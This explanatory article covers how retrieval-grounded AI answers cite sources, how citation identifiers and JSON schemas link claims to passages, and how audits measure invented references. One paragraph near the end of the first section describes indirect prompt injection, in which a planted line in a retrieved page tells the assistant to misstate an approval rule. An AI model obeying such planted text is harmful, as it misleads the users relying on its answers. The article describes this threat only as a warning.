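# Citation identifiers and structured output in retrieval-grounded answers

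## What does it mean for an AI answer to cite its sources?

A language model is a program that continues a text. Many question-answering products use one with a collection of documents. Software searches the collection and gives the model the question and the search results, and the model writes an answer that names some of the retrieved texts as its sources. Researchers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and its product is a retrieval-grounded answer. The citations in such an answer are produced differently from the careful author's footnotes they resemble, and most of the problems with them come from that difference.

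The field has no settled vocabulary. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) sorted 134 papers and found three overlapping aims. In 75% of the papers, researchers wanted a model to cite evidence; in 62%, to attribute its text to evidence; and in 13%, to quote evidence. Attribution covers any link between a text and its source. Citing means inserting a marker that refers to the source, and quoting means copying the source's words. All three link a claim to a passage. A claim is one statement in the answer that can be supported or unsupported on its own. A passage is a piece of source text that the model receives as one citable unit, which may be a whole document, a paragraph or a single sentence.

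### Where a citation comes from

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text so far, and the model computes again. This process doesn't involve looking anything up. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the model can by default select any token at any step, and this freedom allows it to make mistakes.

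Retrieval changes the model's input but not how it generates text. In the standard method, the software joins the question and the top-ranked passages into one long input, and the model continues from there. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for its first draft of an answer. Standard RAG "does not inherently support attribution", as Schreieder and colleagues put it, so developers commonly number the passages and instruct the model to write the right number after each claim.

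A model writes a citation marker such as "[1]" in the same way as it writes the sentence before it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how a model chooses whether to add one. They gave it one numbered document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), a question about the capital of Uganda, an instruction to cite the document only if it was relevant, and the opening words of the answer. After the city's name, the model could continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence. They measured the model's preference between those two tokens and traced which internal parts shifted it. Much depended on whether the same name occurred in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive parts, so the citation may come from a shortcut that runs in parallel with the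 answering. The study covered a single model of 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, and larger systems may work differently.

A language model produces a citation marker such as "[1]" by predicting what text should come next, so the marker can be wrong. No part of the program logs which passage the model relied on and prints it as the marker. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, suspect that pre-training leads models to treat such markers as generic placeholders, only weakly tied to any particular document. They also describe models that write markers for documents that do not exist.

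Some systems use post-hoc citation, which adds citations after the answer is written. A second step compares each statement with the passages and attaches the closest match. This doesn't record which passages the model used either, since the matching step has access only to the model's output and not to how it was produced.

### One answer in two forms

In this invented example, an employee asks a company's assistant how many days a week staff may work remotely and who approves extra days. The software retrieves four passages and gives each a label.

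| Label | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Staff handbook, current edition | Staff may work remotely up to three days a week. |
| P2 | Remote-work procedure | A manager must approve remote days beyond the weekly limit. |
| P3 | Memo, superseded by the handbook | Staff may work remotely up to two days a week. |
| P4 | Office information page | The office is open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |

The company knows that the memo is out of date. The text of P3 gives no hint of it.

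With free-text citations, the answer might run like this:

> According to the staff handbook, staff may work remotely up to three days a week. Under the remote-work procedure, a manager must approve any days beyond that limit.

A free-text citation names a source in the model's own words, by title, author or web address. If an answer cites "the staff handbook", for example, somebody has to work out which document that means, because no software assigned the phrase to a document beforehand.

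The same answer can also take this form:

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {
      "text": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week.",
      "passage": "P1",
      "quote": "up to three days a week"
    },
    {
      "text": "A manager must approve any days beyond that limit.",
      "passage": "P2",
      "quote": "A manager must approve remote days beyond the weekly limit."
    }
  ]
}
```

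"P1" is a citation identifier, a short label that the software gave the passage and that the model repeats to cite it. Each entry in the list is an answer-to-source link, a machine-readable record that ties a stated part of the answer to an identifier. Here it also includes a quotation. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) similarly ask for a document identifier and a verbatim snippet after every claim.

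The layout follows a schema, a formal description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. Output that follows a schema is called structured output. A model may produce it because the prompt asks for it, or because the software blocks every token that would break the schema, a technique called constrained decoding. The employee doesn't have to see the braces, since the assistant's display can turn the list back into ordinary sentences with a link after each.

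The second form differs in that a program can look up "P1". The model still wrote "P1" token by token, just as it wrote "the staff handbook", and it could have written "P3" instead. An identifier doesn't need a schema around it, so a bracketed "[P1]" at the end of an ordinary sentence is also a citation identifier. In-text markers like this are the most common citation style in the research, and Schreieder and colleagues found them in 62% of the papers they examined.

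### A short history

Systems that tie an answer to stored or quoted evidence are older than the current products. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) presented a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browsed the web through typed commands, including one for quoting the open page. If the quoted words appeared on the page, the software stored them with its title and domain name, and the model later wrote its answer from these numbered references. The same month, Google researchers proposed Attributable to Identified Sources, a standard for human judges to decide whether a source backs a statement, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). In March 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's GopherCite, a model of 280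 billion parameters trained to write a claim, a document title and a quotation as one string in a fixed template. Its software could restrict the quotation to words that appeared in the source. OpenAI's commercial interface began enforcing arbitrary schemas in August 2024. In *OpenAI*, a short note on the release, Willison pointed out that the company's earlier modes had never guaranteed valid output, whereas open tools could already do so for models with public weights. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the new model scored 93% with training alone and 100% when invalid tokens were also blocked. The company warned that the values inside a valid output could still be wrong.

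### Four questions about one citation

That warning matters for citations, because a well-formed link can go wrong in several unrelated ways. A reader of the remote-work answer could ask whether the citation resolves, whether the passage supports the claim, whether the passage caused the claim, and whether the claim is true. Slightly different answers give different results:

| Claim | Cited passage | Resolves? | Supports the claim? | Caused the claim? | True? |
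|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days a week | P7 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Three days a week | P4 | Yes | No | Not visible in the output | Yes |
| Three days a week | P1 | Yes | Yes | Not visible in the output | Yes |
| Two days a week | P3 | Yes | Yes | Not visible in the output | No |

A citation resolves if it leads to a source that exists. If the software issued identifiers, the citation must also lead to one of the passages the software supplied. The first row fails this test because there is no P7. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, regard invented references as relatively easy to spot. They give the example of early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval and commonly produced broken links or made-up titles and authors.

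Judging whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgement. A passage supports a claim when its content is enough to establish the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test this by putting "According to" and the source in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. "According to P1, staff may work remotely up to three days a week" passes. Replacing P1 with P4 makes the sentence wrong, even though the claim is true and P4 is a real passage.

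The test only works on a statement whose meaning is complete on its own. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a dialogue system answers "he was 25 years old". A judge must expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before comparing it with the source. Likewise, the judge must expand "any days beyond that limit" in the remote-work answer to "remote days beyond the weekly limit" before comparing it with P2.

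Researchers choose how strict the judge should be. Menick and colleagues told their raters that the evidence had to convince them that the whole answer was true, and that an answer which needed any extra information was unsupported. An answer's groundedness is the share of its claims that the judge finds the retrieved passages support.

It is harder to tell whether the passage caused the claim, because the output doesn't contain the evidence. If a three-day limit is common in the model's training documents, the model could write "three" from memory and attach P1 because P1 happens to agree. The answer would be identical to that of a model that had taken the number from P1. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Other researchers use "faithfulness"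 to mean support alone, so "causal faithfulness" is a safer term when the cited passage must also have led the model to the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. In one example, a model of 7 billion parameters correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of the model's own sentence onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still in the input. Over three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of the model's claims moved to the passage with the pasted words. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, about 3% did. The experiment shows how easily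 a citation moves, which is only indirect evidence about where the answer came from, but it is reason enough not to read a bracketed number as a report of the model's reasoning.

The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead an employee. The citation of P3 for "Staff may work remotely up to two days a week" resolves and fully supports the claim, and the model may even have taken the number straight from the memo. But the claim is no longer true, and anyone who checks the cited passage will only be reassured. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave this problem outside their standard. They fix a time at which the judge reads the statement, but they treat the quality of the source as a separate matter and avoid judging whether the statement is factual.

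Early systems had the same gap. Nakano and colleagues describe a failure in which WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They had asked for references partly because people find it much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is right. This approach is sensible, but training on such judgements rewards a model for choosing references that its judges will find convincing, even when those references do not reflect the evidence fairly.

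A retrieved passage can also contain an attack. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a system will retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. Anyone able to edit the office information page could add a line telling the assistant to say that extra remote days need no approval, and the model would receive that line in the same input as the handbook.

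## Why is a free-text citation hard to verify?

Tracing a free-text citation to its source takes several steps, and each of them can go wrong. Suppose the employee from the remote-work example asks a general-purpose assistant whether remote work affects staff turnover, and the answer includes these two sentences:

> Remote work can help firms keep their staff. Employees who work from home part of the week resign less often, and their managers rate them just as highly, as Okafor and Lindqvist showed in "Remote Work and Staff Turnover in Large Firms" (2019).

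The paper and its authors are made up for this example. Suppose they exist and only the year is wrong. Okafor and Lindqvist published a working paper under this title in 2020 and a revised journal article in 2022.

### Six steps from a sentence to its source

Before a program can verify a free-text citation, it has to find it by recognising surnames, a title and a year in running prose, which the model may have written in any order. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, told models to list their references in fixed fields, but still needed text-matching rules to split each reference into its parts. Vaguer mentions are harder still. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer in which Google's Gemini credited a claim to a Wikipedia page about controversies around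 Elon Musk but gave no link.

Next, the checker must decide which words the citation covers. The example makes one claim about resignations, another about managers' ratings and a broader one in the sentence before. Okafor and Lindqvist may have studied only resignations. In a real case from the EBU study, the assistant Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without citing a source, then cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC further down in the same answer. CBC's reviewer worried that readers would think the names came from CBC.

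Matching the citation to a real document is where the wrong year starts to matter. A title search returns a record from 2020 and another from 2022, and the checker has to decide whether "2019" is a slip or refers to a third work. Zhao and colleagues automated this decision with a score:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap of the authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the venues (journals or conferences). The year score y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the years differ by one, and 0 otherwise. A total of 0.85 or more counts as a match. The example names no journal, so v is 0. The working paper then scores 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.875 and passes. The journal article scores 0.80 and fails, although it is the same work by the same people. An invented reference can come close to 0.80. It scores 0.74 if its title is 90% similar to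 a real one and the year and venue match but the authors don't.

The checker must then obtain the right version. The formula picked the working paper, but the journal article may omit a result that was cut after review, and the citation doesn't specify which version to read. News articles have the same problem because other sites republish them. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article through a copy on Yahoo News.

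A citation takes longest to check when the claim isn't in the source. Without a page number, a checker has to go through the whole paper before concluding that the claim is missing. According to EBU, reviewers at the Swiss broadcaster SRF had this problem with a ChatGPT answer about China's exports. Many of the figures were in neither of the two cited sources, and SRF found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were true. Some assistants cited a site's front page, which might have changed by the time anyone looked. Careful checking is slow even for specialists. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers, and most of those models gave no citations.

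The checker must find the passage before judging whether it supports the claim. This judgement is just as hard when the citation is an identifier. But with a free-text citation, an earlier mistake may leave the checker judging the wrong document.

### Five kinds of failure

People often call all bad citations "hallucinated", which hides differences that matter for fixing them. The example could fail in at least five ways:

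| Failure | In the example | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | Nobody wrote such a paper | No match, or a real paper with a similar title |
| Real work, wrong details | The paper is from 2020 or 2022, not 2019 | A near match |
| Dead or wrong link | The answer links to an error page or the journal's home page | No article, or the wrong one |
| Real work without the claim | The paper never mentions managers' ratings | A perfect match, and nothing wrong until someone reads the paper |
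| Unclear scope | The citation may cover one, two or three claims | Different checkers test different claims |

These failures can occur together or separately. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted citations by whether the source was right and whether it contained the information. One category covered links that led to a different source from the one named, but one that still contained the information.

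*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews research which found that when models cite real papers, the title is the most accurate field and the DOI is the least accurate. Unfortunately, the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each article, is also the field that a program can check most easily.

Dead links also come in two kinds, stale links to pages that once existed and hallucinated links to pages that never did. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so this test can mislabel a real page that nobody archived. The distinction is still useful because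 a developer can reduce stale links with a fresher search index, which won't help with a model that makes up addresses.

### Why invented references look real

After writing "as Okafor and Lindqvist showed in", a model continues with what typically follows such words in its training text, which is a title with words from the field and then a plausible year. If the model has seen a paper often enough, the most likely continuation is its exact title. For a less famous paper, it may be a blend of several titles. The model produces the correct title and the blend by the same process, since it looks nothing up.

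The errors that Zhao and colleagues found by hand fit this account. Models paired a genuine journal with a title it never published. They combined surnames from a field into teams that had never written together. They wrote correctly formatted DOIs that led nowhere, and titles that closely paraphrased real ones. Each part looked right by itself. Rao and colleagues suspect that research agents similarly blend the patterns of several retrieved pages into a web address that doesn't exist, but they couldn't test this without access to the companies' systems.

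Training may also discourage a model from leaving the reference out. EBU cites OpenAI researchers who argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. None of the ten commercial models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) produced citations unless the prompt asked for them, so a developer who requires five references for every paragraph may get some that are invented.

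### Four models under five sets of instructions

Zhao and colleagues measured how often such references fail when a model has only its training to draw on. They used 144 questions, such as requests for the evidence behind a claim, with 24 from each of six groups of academic fields. The models were Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller models with public weights, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B. Each had to write an academic paragraph and a reference list, under five sets of instructions:

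- **Baseline:** write one paragraph with five citations.
- **Temporal:** give five citations, all published within a stated range of years. Every range ended in 2025, and the median length was five years.
- **Survey:** compare three or four approaches, with eight citations.
- **Non-disclosure:** give five citations, and don't claim access to memorised training documents. This imitates the rules of some commercial writing assistants.
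- **Combined:** follow all three restrictions, with eight citations.

This produced 2,880 answers and 17,443 citations. A program checked each citation's DOI, if it had one, against Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. It then searched Crossref and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar by title, and scored up to five candidates from each with the formula above. It labelled a citation "existing" if the score was 0.85 or higher, "unresolved" from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "fabricated" below 0.60 or if the searches found no candidate.

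The table gives the percentage of existing citations, followed by the percentage of fabricated ones. The rest were unresolved.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 6.8 / 36.9 | 9.0 / 44.2 |
| Temporal | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 1.4 / 45.5 |
| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 2.0 / 54.7 |
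| Non-disclosure | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 7.8 / 41.0 |
| Combined | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.8 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

No model reached 50% under any instructions. Of the single restrictions, the date range lowered this figure the most, presumably because models' knowledge of recent literature is weakest. Yet when the instructions set a date range, at most 2.6% of the models' citations fell outside it. A program that checked only the format and the years would have accepted nearly all of these citations.

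The survey instructions helped Claude Sonnet and hurt Qwen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude could draw on more real references. The non-disclosure rule only slightly changed the share of references that existed, but under it the models supplied fewer DOIs, which made their references harder to check.

The unresolved citations make up 36% to 61% of the total, depending on the model and instructions. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 citations by hand, including 35 from this group. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and 15 remained unclear. If those proportions hold throughout, the true fabrication rate is between 33% and 75%. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers shouldn't assume an unresolved citation is real.

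The study has other limits. The two databases are incomplete, so some real workshop papers may count as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues tried only one wording of each set of instructions and didn't check whether the real references supported the claims. Companies have since released stronger models. Most importantly here, no model had retrieved passages to cite, so the results show how large the problem is when models cite from memory, but not how much citation identifiers would help.

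Other audits of invented references report widely varying rates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* checked 69,557 citations and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% were hallucinated, depending on the conditions. *GhostCite* (2026) found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and switching on web search had no consistent effect. These rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers asked for references in different ways and counted different errors, a problem that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* discusses at length.

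### What deployed assistants get wrong

Commercial assistants usually search the web before answering, and they cite web pages more often than journal articles. Audits of such products go back at least to 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang examined the citations of generative search engines.

Rao and colleagues tested whether the links in such answers work. For ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 5% and 18% of links didn't resolve, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, so long reports don't have to be this unreliable. For four OpenAI models with ordinary web search, none of the dead links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models were writing addresses without retrieving them.

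In a second test, three newer models answered questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of their 168,021 links failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate ranged from 4% in mathematics to 17% in healthcare and medicine.

CJR describes a February 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original within the first three results, but the AI tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Grok 3 also gave links that led to error pages in 154 of 200 cases. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Few people use an assistant this way, and the researchers ran each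 query only once, but the task isolates the step of matching a text to its source well.

The EBU study is closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of four assistants, then judged 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. This category combines several failures, including missing sources and sources that don't support the claim. The broadcasters have a stake in how assistants treat their work, but their examples are hard to dismiss. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but don't support the claims. Perplexity once listed nine articles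 from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, including one about a mumps outbreak.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit by Salesforce AI Research, also found unsupported claims in answers from generative search engines and deep research agents. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the deep research configurations, as judged by a language model whose judgements the researchers had compared with those of human raters.

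Medical answers show the same gap between a working link and a supported claim. In SourceCheckup, a test of whether cited sources support the medical statements in chatbots' answers, valid links didn't guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved documents. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes that result and raises another question important in medicine, which is whether the source is good enough for the decision at hand. A small or outdated trial may fully support a sentence and still be a poor basis for treatment. In a separate audit in February 2025, researchers asked five public chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, about half of the answers were inaccurate and incomplete, though that figure doesn't cover their citations.

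### What readers do with citations

These problems would matter less if readers checked citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants trusted the answers more when citations were present, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or suspicious people may have been more likely to check. The result doesn't separate these explanations because participants chose whether to check.

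Few readers seem to open the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, only 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap is partly because fewer people use chatbots for news. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that among ChatGPT users alone, one in four say they click through to links. All these figures are self-reported.

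Of the chatbot users who click through to a source, 44% do so to verify facts, more often than people who arrive from search engines or social media. Physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. Some judged the reliability of the source and its methods, which is sensible, but a paper in a reputable journal may not address the claim that a model attributes to it.

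These mistakes can also hurt publishers. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### The case for free-text citations

Free-text citations still have an advantage over identifiers, which can only point to passages that the software supplied. If the search missed the most important paper on remote work, a model can still name it in prose, and a researcher may be glad of the lead even if the year is wrong. In Claude Sonnet's best result, 47.5% of the works it named from memory were real and identifiable, which is poor for a reference list but may still give a researcher useful leads.

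People can also read a free-text citation without the system that produced it. Someone reading a printed memo ten years later can still understand "Okafor and Lindqvist, 'Remote Work and Staff Turnover in Large Firms'", but would need the list of passages to understand "P1", unless the software had replaced that label with a full reference.

A good lookup catches many fabricated citations. In the hand-checked sample, Zhao and colleagues agreed with their program's label for 31 of the 32 citations it had marked as existing and 29 of the 33 it had marked as fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a classifier that uses only the text of the reference, without a database. When tested on citations from models it hadn't been trained on, it ranked a random hallucinated citation as more suspicious than a random real one about 83% of the time.

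Rao and colleagues also let models correct their own links. They gave three models a tool that tests whether a page loads and, if it doesn't, looks for an archived copy. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing the same bad links, so 7.5% still failed. For the three stronger models, the tool couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of these links in a real browser, most of them opened.

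Neither lookup tests whether the cited source supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues' program compares bibliographic records, and the link checker tests whether an address works without reading the page.

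## How are passages labelled and linked to parts of an answer?

A developer who controls the retrieved text can label it before the model writes anything. The developer has to decide how much text each label covers, what the label looks like, and how the output links the label to part of the answer.

### How much text one label covers

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, compares three sizes of citable unit. The largest is a whole document. If a staff handbook has a single label, the model only has to pick the right document, but an employee looking for the rule on remote work has to search the whole handbook. A block, or chunk, is a paragraph or similar stretch of a document. The model must choose among more labels, but the employee has only a paragraph to read. With line ranges, the software numbers every line and the model writes something like "L42-L47". This takes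 the employee to the exact lines, but OpenAI warns that it is harder for the model.

OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems because they are easier for the model than lines and more useful to the reader than documents. It gives no measurements to support this, but its own example shows another good reason to avoid very small units. In a handbook much like the one in the remote-work case, line 1 allows three remote days a week, line 2 requires a manager's approval for more, and line 3 allows exceptions for approved accommodations. Citing line 1 alone is precise, but an employee who reads only that line won't learn about the exceptions, whereas a citation of the whole block shows all three lines.

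Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature of the programming interface for its Claude models, automatically splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model can then cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Lists and transcripts don't divide neatly into sentences, so developers can also submit their own blocks, which the software leaves whole. For search software that returns paragraphs, *引用*, the Chinese edition of the *Citations* page, advises submitting each paragraph as plain text if the model should be able to cite single sentences from it, and as a ready-made block if not.

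A citation can also point to part of a sentence. In passage P1, "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week", the most important words are "up to three days a week", which run from character 24 to character 46, counting from zero. A model is poorly suited to producing those numbers because it processes tokens rather than characters. It can more easily copy the words and let the software find their position.

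Copying has its own drawbacks, so *How to get a RAG application to add citations*, a guide from the makers of the LangChain programming framework, suggests splitting the documents into units of a sentence or two instead. Citing a unit is then roughly equivalent to quoting it, and the model only has to write a label. LangChain recommends testing both approaches.

The answer needs dividing too. A system might cite an exact sentence of the handbook but attach the citation to a whole paragraph of the answer, leaving the employee to guess which claim it supports. A citation can also cover too little of the answer. Cohere's *RAG Citations*, which documents a similar feature from another model company, includes an answer about penguins with a citation covering only the word "Antarctica". According to the cited document, emperor penguins live only there. "Antarctica" isn't a claim, so anyone checking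 the citation must first reconstruct the claim from the rest of the sentence. Small spans are useful for highlighting the crucial word on a screen, but they make it harder to check whether the source supports the answer.

### Choosing the identifier

The remote-work example uses the labels "P1" to "P4". A developer could instead use the long random identifiers that databases often assign to their records, but these are harder for a model to copy. A hypothetical model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time would get a one-token label right at that same rate, but a twenty-token label right only about 98% of the time.

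Short sequential labels make errors rarer but harder to detect. If the model writes "P3" instead of "P1", the citation still resolves, but it leads to the superseded memo. If the model gets one character of a long random label wrong, the result almost certainly matches no passage, so the software can catch the mistake. A label of three or four random characters is a possible compromise.

Plain numbers can also be confused with numbers in the sources. A retrieved research paper may contain "[3]" as a reference to its own bibliography, and a model that copies the sentence may copy the "[3]" too. OpenAI's recommended marker avoids this by using three characters that Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, reserves for private use. One opens the marker, one separates its parts and one closes it. Ordinary text almost never contains these characters, so a program can find the markers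 reliably. The marker's parts are the word "cite", an identifier such as `turn0file1` and, if the developer wants one, a line range.

OpenAI recommends these characters mainly because its models were trained on similar markers. It warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors, especially when the model has little room for reasoning or the task is difficult. This is plausible, and OpenAI knows how it trained its models, but the guide gives no error rates. The advice also may not apply to other companies' models, which may have learned other formats.

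The guide also calls for stable identifiers, which stay the same for a source from run to run. OpenAI's recommended identifiers don't guarantee this. The number after "turn" goes up with each call to the search tool, so the handbook might be `turn0file1` today and `turn1file0` tomorrow. The numbering does keep labels from repeating across searches in one conversation. The best solution is probably to give each passage two identifiers. The software keeps a permanent one, gives the model a short one for the current conversation, and stores the table that connects them. The table is needed to look up which passage "P1" referred to in last month's answer.

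A title makes a poor identifier because several editions of the handbook may share it, but it is still useful for the model to see. Anthropic lets developers attach a title and a "context" note to each document, and the model can read both but can't cite them. In the remote-work example, the company could use the note on P3 to tell the model that the handbook has replaced the memo, which might prevent the two-day answer.

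An identifier should also be separate from a locator, which is the precise position that the reader sees, such as "lines 8–13" or "paragraph 21". OpenAI advises that the model should generally write only the identifier and the developer's software should work out the locator, since mixing the two too early tends to cause formatting errors. Its guide also includes instructions for making the model write line ranges, as an option for developers who need them.

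Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that forces Claude's output to follow a schema, which can include a fixed list of permitted values. The model may still return a permitted value with different capitalisation, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values and to avoid values that differ only in case. A system that labels one passage "Pa" and another "PA" could confuse the two.

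### Four forms of link

The same two claims from the remote-work answer can carry their identifiers in at least four ways.

**Markers in prose.** The model writes ordinary sentences and puts a label after each:

> Staff may work remotely up to three days a week. [P1] A manager must approve any days beyond that limit. [P2]

This is readable and needs no schema, but the scope of each marker can be unclear. If the model joins the two sentences with "and" and puts "[P1] [P2]" at the end, a program can't tell which half goes with which passage. How clear the scope is depends largely on the instructions. One of OpenAI's sample prompts puts citations at the end of the paragraph, or within it if the paragraph is long. Another puts them at the end of the supported sentence, or within the sentence if it has several supported clauses. The second works better for developers who want to check individual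 claims.

**One list for the whole answer.** The model returns JSON, a common text format for data with named fields:

```json
{
  "answer": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week. A manager must approve any days beyond that limit.",
  "passages": ["P1", "P2"]
}
```

LangChain's first example of a citation schema has this shape, with an answer and a list of source numbers. A program can read this output without text-matching rules and look up both passages. But the list doesn't show which passage supports which claim. P1 could support the first claim and P2 the second, or the reverse, or both passages could support one claim and leave the other unsupported.

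Each listed passage must be linked to at least one claim, but could be linked to any group of them. With n claims there are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, so m passages allow (2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ different sets of links. Two claims and two passages allow 3² = 9 sets, while five claims and four passages allow 31⁴ = 923,521.

Suppose the model adds a third sentence, "Staff must request extra days a week in advance", which none of the passages support. The list can stay the same, so a reader sees three claims followed by two real sources, with no sign that one claim is unsupported. To find it, a checker would have to compare every claim with every listed passage.

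A single list of sources is enough for an answer that makes one claim. In an example from LangChain's guide, source 1 gives Suzy's height as 6'2" and source 3 gives Brian's as three inches less. Asked for Brian's height, the model answers 5'11" and lists sources 1 and 3, since the claim depends on both. The remote-work answer has the same kind of list, but each passage supports a separate claim, and the list doesn't show which passage supports which claim.

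**A list of claims.** Each claim carries its own identifiers:

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {
      "text": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week.",
      "passages": ["P1"]
    },
    {
      "text": "A manager must approve any days beyond that limit.",
      "passages": ["P2"]
    }
  ]
}
```

An unsupported third sentence would now need its own entry. The model could leave that entry's list of passages empty, and the software could then flag or hide the claim. A schema can forbid empty lists, but this may produce wrong citations, because a model that has to name a passage for every claim will name one even when nothing fits.

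The model also divides the answer into claims, and it can put two claims into one "text" field. The wording of a claim affects which passages it needs. "A manager must approve any days beyond that limit" needs only P2. "A manager must approve remote days beyond three a week" needs P1 for the number and P2 for the approval. The model should list both passages for the second claim, but a bare list doesn't show whether they are needed together or each would be enough alone.

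**Claims with quotations.** The model also copies the words that it relies on:

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {
      "text": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week.",
      "evidence": [
        {"passage": "P1", "quote": "up to three days a week"}
      ]
    },
    {
      "text": "A manager must approve any days beyond that limit.",
      "evidence": [
        {"passage": "P2", "quote": "A manager must approve remote days beyond the weekly limit."}
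      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

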